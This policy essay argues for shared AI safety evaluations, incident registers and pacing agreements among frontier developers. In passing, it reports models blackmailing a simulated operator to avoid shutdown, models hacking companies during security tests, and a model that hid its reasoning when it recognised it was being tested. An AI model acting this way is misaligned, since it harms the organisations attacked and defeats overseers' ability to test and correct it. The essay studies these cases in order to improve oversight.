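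A standard reporting format would have made the two ARC-AGI-3 scores much less confusing. Every report should give the exact version of the model, the tools it had, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the settings for memory and reasoning. Developers could then repeat each other's tests years later, as long as someone had kept the old model.

Access terms, the agreements that let testers use an unreleased model, set how many days the testers get, what records they may keep and who can see the results first. Lawyers may need months to negotiate them, but the same agreement can cover every later model. The terms also affect how much outsiders trust a result. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, so Epoch had to show that this hadn't inflated the scores of OpenAI's models.

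### Rules for renewal

A regulator could approve the procedure for making a test and leave the individual items to the convener. This would restore much of the favourable timing of the drug case. If a procedure takes a year to approve and remains sound for five, four-fifths of its useful life is left after approval, even if the convener has to replace the items every few months. The FDA didn't need this approach when it qualified seven particular proteins, because those proteins weren't going to change.

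New test items may be harder or easier than the old ones, even if both sets were made in the same way. When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimates for existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation. A convener should therefore run both sets on the same retired and open-weight models before switching. These should include some fairly recent models, because the two sets can't be compared using a weak model that fails every item.

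Approval of each set of items should also end on a fixed date. Six months seems a reasonable default given the lifetimes in the table, though METR's suite would have needed attention sooner. Without a fixed date, members have little reason to look for problems in a test that their models pass, although having one means that a test will sometimes be retired while it still works. The convener should be able to extend the approval by showing that the test still meets the original conditions. If the approval lapses and no replacement is ready, developers should have to report that no valid test exists, rather than continue citing the old one for new models.

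Reserve items, which the convener never shows to developers, help show whether models have learned the answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 scored problems in Tier 4, while Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those it did not. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 18 and 50 percent, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. If access had helped the models, they should have done better on the problems OpenAI had.

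Twenty items are too few for a firm conclusion, and Epoch didn't find the difference for GPT-5.4 Pro statistically significant. For a model that solves half the problems, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 reserve items and about seven with 200. Reserve items also become less reliable with use, because a developer that runs its own model can record every question. When METR runs its private tasks on open models, it uses only providers that agree to keep no data. A consortium should ask its members for the same agreement and retire reserve items after a set number of uses.

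The consortium should repeat the test at each major release, and whenever a developer changes the tools or settings enough to affect the result. A short version would usually be enough for minor updates. If three members each released four important models a year and each evaluation took one to two weeks, one team would need 12 to 24 weeks a year. Frontier developers can afford this, but somebody has to pay for the team in advance. METR, citing limited capacity, lists GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models for which it has published no time horizon.

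### How to tell that a test has expired

A test can stop being valid before its expiry date, often while it still produces precise-looking numbers. METR (2026) noticed that as its test suite became too easy, the results depended more on how it analysed them. Correcting one statistical mistake in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent but had less effect on older ones. The convener should look for warning signs like this every time it runs a test.

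| Warning | How to check |
|---|---|
| Most new models score near the maximum | Compare scores with a limit set when the test was approved |
| The result depends on the method of analysis | Have a second team analyse the same runs |
| Models fail mainly on faulty items | Ask engineers to review the items that models still fail |
| Models know the answers | Compare scores on public and reserve items; ask models to complete an item from a fragment |
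| Models behave differently when they recognise the test | Remove the clues, or change the model's internal activity, and run the test again |

Whether to retire a test should depend on whether recognising it changes a model's behaviour, not on recognition alone. In Li and colleagues' study, three leading models identified records from a selection of benchmarks as evaluations more than 83 percent of the time on average, so retiring every test that models recognise would remove many at once with nothing to replace them. If removing the clues that reveal a test makes a model deceive its supervisors noticeably more often, the convener should suspend the test for that model and warn anyone who has relied on the result.

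Incidents provide a check that doesn't depend on the test. If a model passes a test for unauthorised hacking and later breaks into a company's network under conditions the test was supposed to cover, the convener should withdraw the approval at once and find out what the test missed. This is one reason to keep test results and incident reports in the same format. Nobody can compare them if the report of the break-in doesn't name the model version and the tools it was using.

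## Applying the tests to actual and proposed AI projects

Checking a test against later incidents requires developers to share both, but rival developers have shared little so far. Their record since 2023 helps in judging the more ambitious projects that people now propose.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Five days earlier, these four companies and three others had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, including one to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024.

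In October 2023 the Forum and several philanthropists announced the AI Safety Fund, worth more than $10 million. It pays outside researchers to develop evaluations and ways of probing models for dangerous abilities. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, administered it at first. The fund's size is close to what the Critical Path Institute had raised by the time it launched the drug consortium, but the drug firms also contributed data and laboratory work.

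The fund passes the participation test easily. Even if the four founders had paid for all of it, each would have spent about $2.5 million, which a company might pay for the publicity alone. Outsiders do the research, so no member has to show its rivals anything. The fund is therefore weak evidence that developers would join a project that required them to share their own models or methods. The Forum's 2025 information-sharing agreement is more demanding, but outsiders can't tell how much information members share.

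### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already on sale, and the testers used the same kind of interface as business customers. Each company switched off some of its models' filters for the other's testers, because the filters would have blocked many of the test prompts. The results therefore describe the models themselves more than the products customers used.

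The two companies published their findings on the same day in August. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in its tests for made-up facts. They gave few wrong answers as a result, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made more mistakes. The Claude models were good at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

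Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including requests about weapons. All the models, including Anthropic's own, sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

Each company learned something about its own models that it might have missed, and each published some unflattering results about itself. But the exercise had no neutral convener. Unlike the drug firms whose pathologists graded the rat kidneys, the companies hadn't agreed on common tests or how to score them. Each used tests it had developed largely for its own models. The results also became dated quickly, since OpenAI released GPT-5 before they came out.

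Access was also fragile. In early August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests. A permanent arrangement would need a separate access agreement that a commercial dispute couldn't end.

### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in an essay on September 12, 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

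The companies had first wanted to create the body with the government. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. This account comes from *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting from unnamed sources.

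According to the same summary, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. It would also set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. The working group hasn't settled whether the Authority should run tests itself, how it would divide that work with the federal testing centre, or what its membership rules would be. Meta and many open-model developers would be outside the first round of evaluations, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

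The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported a target launch date of the end of 2026 or early 2027. A news aggregator later claimed that the Authority had formally launched in October, but that conflicts with the reported timetable, and no announcement from the three companies appears to support it. As of early December 2026, the Authority is best treated as a plan.

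Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards authority modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A federal agency supervises FINRA. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the AI version would have no government supervisor and that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

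The choice suggests that the founders see their main problem as getting rivals to keep their promises and the public to believe that they do. The drug firms' problem was that nobody had shown which kidney markers worked. A self-regulator can make its members use a good test, but somebody has to develop the test first. If the Authority accredits auditors before good tests exist, the auditors will mostly check paperwork.

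The Authority could still help a research consortium by deciding which tests count for every member, much as the FDA does when it qualifies a marker. But the FDA doesn't sell drugs, whereas three companies that choose the tests for their own models will be tempted to choose ones they pass. The Authority would therefore need independent scientists with the final say on each test. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation.

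### What prompted each step

No law required any of these projects. The Forum followed the White House commitments, while governments were deciding whether to regulate. The AI Safety Fund came a week before Britain's first international summit on AI safety. The 2025 exercise is the best example of cooperation without obvious outside pressure. The Authority followed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 and a failed attempt at federal oversight.

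Governments have also prompted commitments that each company carries out alone. The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris that supports better incident reporting and a public directory of non-sensitive test results. France's announcement gave no timetable for it and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

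Incidents and political pressure can therefore start a project, but they are a less reliable source of regulatory credit than drug regulation was. The FDA wanted kidney data every year, whether or not a drug had recently been in the news. A developer that joins a project to calm the public after an attack has less reason to stay once public attention fades. The best time to settle budgets, access terms and exit rules is soon after an incident, when developers would look bad if they refused.

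### Five projects compared

The table applies the participation test, (B + R) × u > C/n + L + S + H, to five projects. The entries are judgements about a typical frontier developer under present law, and they assume no improvements to the projects' designs.

| Term | Incident register | Mutual testing before release | Test for biological misuse | Training method against deception | Agreement on pace |
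|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: benefit to own product | High: similar faults occur at several firms | Moderate: rivals may find faults the owner missed | Low: most victims wouldn't be customers | High for followers, low for the leader | Moderate: more time for repairs |
| R: regulatory credit | Low: few rules reward sharing | Low: no regulator has promised to accept the results | High if a government qualifies the test | Low: regulators seldom prescribe methods | Low: the US president opposes a slowdown |
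| u: useful life left | High if reports take days, low if they take months | Moderate: every new model needs testing | High: the procedure can outlast its questions | Moderate: rivals may discover the method themselves | Uncertain: talks could take longer than the danger allows |
| C/n: share of cost | Low: a small staff | Low: some weeks of work per model | Moderate: biologists and a secure laboratory | High: trials on large models | High: each firm bears its own delay |
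| L: legal risk | Low: no need to discuss prices or plans | Moderate: testers can guess release dates | Low: ordinary joint research | Moderate: rivals may agree to do less research | Very high: it restrains output |
| S: advantage to rivals | Moderate: reports reveal how systems work | High: testers see unreleased abilities | Low: nobody sells the test | Very high: it may improve rivals' products | High: firms outside keep moving |
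| H: harm from leaks | High: lawsuits and lost customers | Moderate: embarrassing results | High if the marking guide circulates | Moderate: a leak gives the method to outsiders | Low: the terms would be public |
| Term that decides | H | S | R | S | L, then S |
| Would firms join? | Yes, after a redesign | Only for models already on sale | Yes, if a regulator accepts the test | No | Not without a law |

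### An incident and near-miss register

A register would collect reports of failures and near-misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't). Developers have a strong reason to want one because they keep having similar accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from 2026 besides the Hugging Face attack. On July 30, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into three organisations. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a security test gave it access to the internet.

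Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a security test. Google disclosed this on September 18, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. If Google knew about the break-ins at the time, a warning to the other developers might have led OpenAI to check its own test environment before July.

An AI incident register lacks the legal force that makes drug firms report incidents, so it has to overcome H. A leaked report could lead to lawsuits, frighten customers and lower a firm's share price. The share price has mattered more to Anthropic since it listed on the stock market on November 19.

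This example, with invented figures, shows how a redesign could change a developer's decision. Three developers set up a register for incident warnings, which stay useful for 13 weeks. Under the first design, they exchange full reports with names at a quarterly meeting, so on average they share an incident six and a half weeks after it happens, when half the warning's useful life has passed. Under the second, engineers report to a neutral convener, whose staff remove names and product details and send out a warning within a week of the incident.

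| Term | Quarterly meeting, named reports | Convener, warning within a week |
|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 10 |
| R | 2 | 2 |
| u | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| C/n | 6/3 = 2 | 9/3 = 3 |
| L | 1 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 1 |
| H | 7 | 2 |
| Expected gain | 7 | 11 |
| Expected loss | 14 | 7 |

The developer stays out of the first register but joins the second, even though the second has higher staff costs for the convener and its warnings are less helpful with details removed. The developer joins only if reports are both faster and anonymous. Faster reports with names would raise the gain to $12.9 million, still below the $14 million loss, and anonymous reports at quarterly meetings would bring a gain of $6 million and a loss of $7 million. With only three members, a rival may guess whose accident a report describes, so $2 million for H may be too low, but the developer would still join if H were as high as about $6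 million.

A company could still join the register without reporting its own incidents. A member gets B from other firms' reports, while H comes from its own, so it does best by joining and reporting nothing. The register could send full warnings only to members that report regularly, and the embedded evaluators described below could check whether a member had left anything out. Legislators could help by reducing penalties for incidents that a company reported promptly.

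The convener will also have to sort a lot of reports. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents acted outside bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. Members could send counts for each common kind of case and full accounts of the serious ones, such as the September 20 case in which an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it.

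The register is failing if the public learns of serious incidents that members never reported. The convener should compare the register with press reports every quarter. Few reports are also a bad sign, because a developer that runs thousands of agents and reports no near-misses is probably not looking for them.

### Mutual testing of models

Elon Musk proposed in September that competing developers test one another's models before release, Fladgate reports. The 2025 exercise came too late to prevent a bad launch. Testing earlier would be more useful, but it raises S, because each developer's engineers would see rivals' unreleased models, with the leading developer revealing more than it learned.

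The developers could exchange tests without giving each other access to their models. Each would send its best tests to the convener, whose staff would run all of them on every member's model, using that member's computers. Each member would see the full results for its own model, and the company that wrote a test would learn only whether the test worked. The convener could also apply one marking scheme to all the models, which the 2025 exercise lacked.

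The convener's staff won't know a test as well as the engineers who wrote it, so they would still be less likely to notice odd behaviour and follow it up. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has begun working with could do part of this work, since they have ongoing access to the company's systems.

Evaluators also have to be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract of that size gives the evaluator a strong reason to keep its client happy. A consortium could reduce this problem by collecting fees from all members and assigning the evaluators itself.

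Testing does little good if nobody acts on the result. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised safety tests about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rivals would have met the same difficulty. Since competitors can't safely agree on a pass mark, a regulator or a large buyer has to attach consequences to the result.

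A mutual testing project is in trouble when members keep offering only models already on sale, or when reports regularly arrive after the tested model's release. Another warning sign would be a developer giving testers less time with each new model.

### A shared test for biological misuse

Of the five projects, this one most resembles the kidney markers. Every frontier developer needs to know whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and no customer chooses a model because its maker had a better test for that. Developers would therefore lose little competitive advantage by building the test together. Several could also share the cost of hiring biologists, who are expensive and scarce.

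B is the weak point because most of the people at risk aren't customers, so R has to compensate. If a government institute qualified the test, a developer could settle a difficult question once. Without that prospect, each company will probably keep its own test and report the result in its own way.

The developers should approach the institute before they build anything, as drug firms do with a letter of intent. If the institute also holds the marking guide and runs the final test itself, H falls to a level most developers could accept.

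A list of questions would soon become too easy. A comparison of two groups of volunteers, only one of which has the model's help, would stay useful for longer. It would measure how far each group gets with a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Such a trial can take months, so the institute might run it once a year and use the questions for quick checks in between.

Failure should be visible within about a year. If the developers have spent money on studies and no regulator has said what evidence it would accept, R is still close to zero and members will start to leave. If the test is approved but developers still cite private biology tests in their safety reports, the approval isn't worth much to them.

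### A shared training method against deception

A joint method for preventing deception would be very valuable to the public, but the leading developer has little reason to share a general training method like this. It can already use its own method without joining a consortium, so B is small and S is very large, and no realistic saving from sharing costs makes up for this.

Companies that are behind would be glad to join, but they have the least to teach. A consortium of these companies might still do useful work, and it might push the leader to publish more if customers came to trust the members' models for their honesty.

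Sharing a training method carries a risk that sharing a test doesn't. If every developer uses the same method and it has a hidden flaw, all their models may learn to deceive in the same circumstances. The members could also all believe the method was working when it had only taught the models to hide the problem better.

The most useful design change is to make the project much smaller. The members could pay outside researchers to find repairs for particular kinds of deception in retired or open-weight models. The convener would sort and publish the repairs, and each developer would then adapt them privately, which would preserve the variety of methods.

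Even the smaller project can go wrong. If members supply only models too old for any findings to apply to current ones, or if the leader sends junior staff who listen but never present, S is still keeping the useful knowledge from being shared.

### An agreement on the pace of development

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out the best-known plan for slowing AI development. Amodei wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

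He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and protect their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. He doesn't propose to stop training. He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two would be well spent.

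The plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access so they can inspect its training as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun it.

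Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. At the same time, Anthropic announced that it was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, no incident prompted the decision.

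The second step should be judged as an agreement between rivals rather than as joint research. The first deciding test is L, because the agreement would limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds other legal risks, including those involving trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to their companies. The directors of a newly listed company may have to explain to shareholders why they agreed to sell less.

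Even if a waiver removed the antitrust risk, S would remain an obstacle. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay would erase nearly half of a three-month lead. Adding members doesn't reduce the sales each firm loses during the delay, but it does leave fewer rivals free to pull ahead. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. Conditional promises like these could support an agreement or undermine it, depending on whether anyone can verify compliance.

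Verification is hard because it isn't clear what to measure. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice or how to enforce it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with arms control. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance, and later treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators would see much more, but only at companies that let them in.

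Political support is also thin. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Some critics distrust the motive. The American Conservative argues that the plan would create a cartel of established companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Others think the plan asks too little. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks even the standards Anthropic wants others to copy are badly inadequate.

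These objections are much stronger against a private agreement than against a law. A law that applied to every large developer selling in the United States would reduce both L and S, but it wouldn't eliminate S because it wouldn't cover foreign developers of downloadable models.

The law would also work better if it set conditions that an inspector can check, rather than a limit on how fast AI improves. Under Amodei's outline, a developer would have to assess risks to alignment, monitoring and security before training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block the work if they found the risks unacceptable. An embedded evaluator can see whether a company did the assessment and fixed the problems it found, without anyone having to agree on how fast AI is improving. Companies could learn to complete the assessments quickly without becoming any safer, so the regulator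 would need good tests, which a research consortium could supply.

How OpenAI and Google respond to Anthropic's six-week delay will be an early sign of whether voluntary pacing can work. If they take comparable time over their next training runs, developers may trust each other enough to cooperate further. If they use the six weeks to catch up, the next developer to consider a delay will expect its rivals to do the same. It would also be a bad sign if evaluators could see finished models but not training records, because they couldn't tell whether anyone had slowed down.
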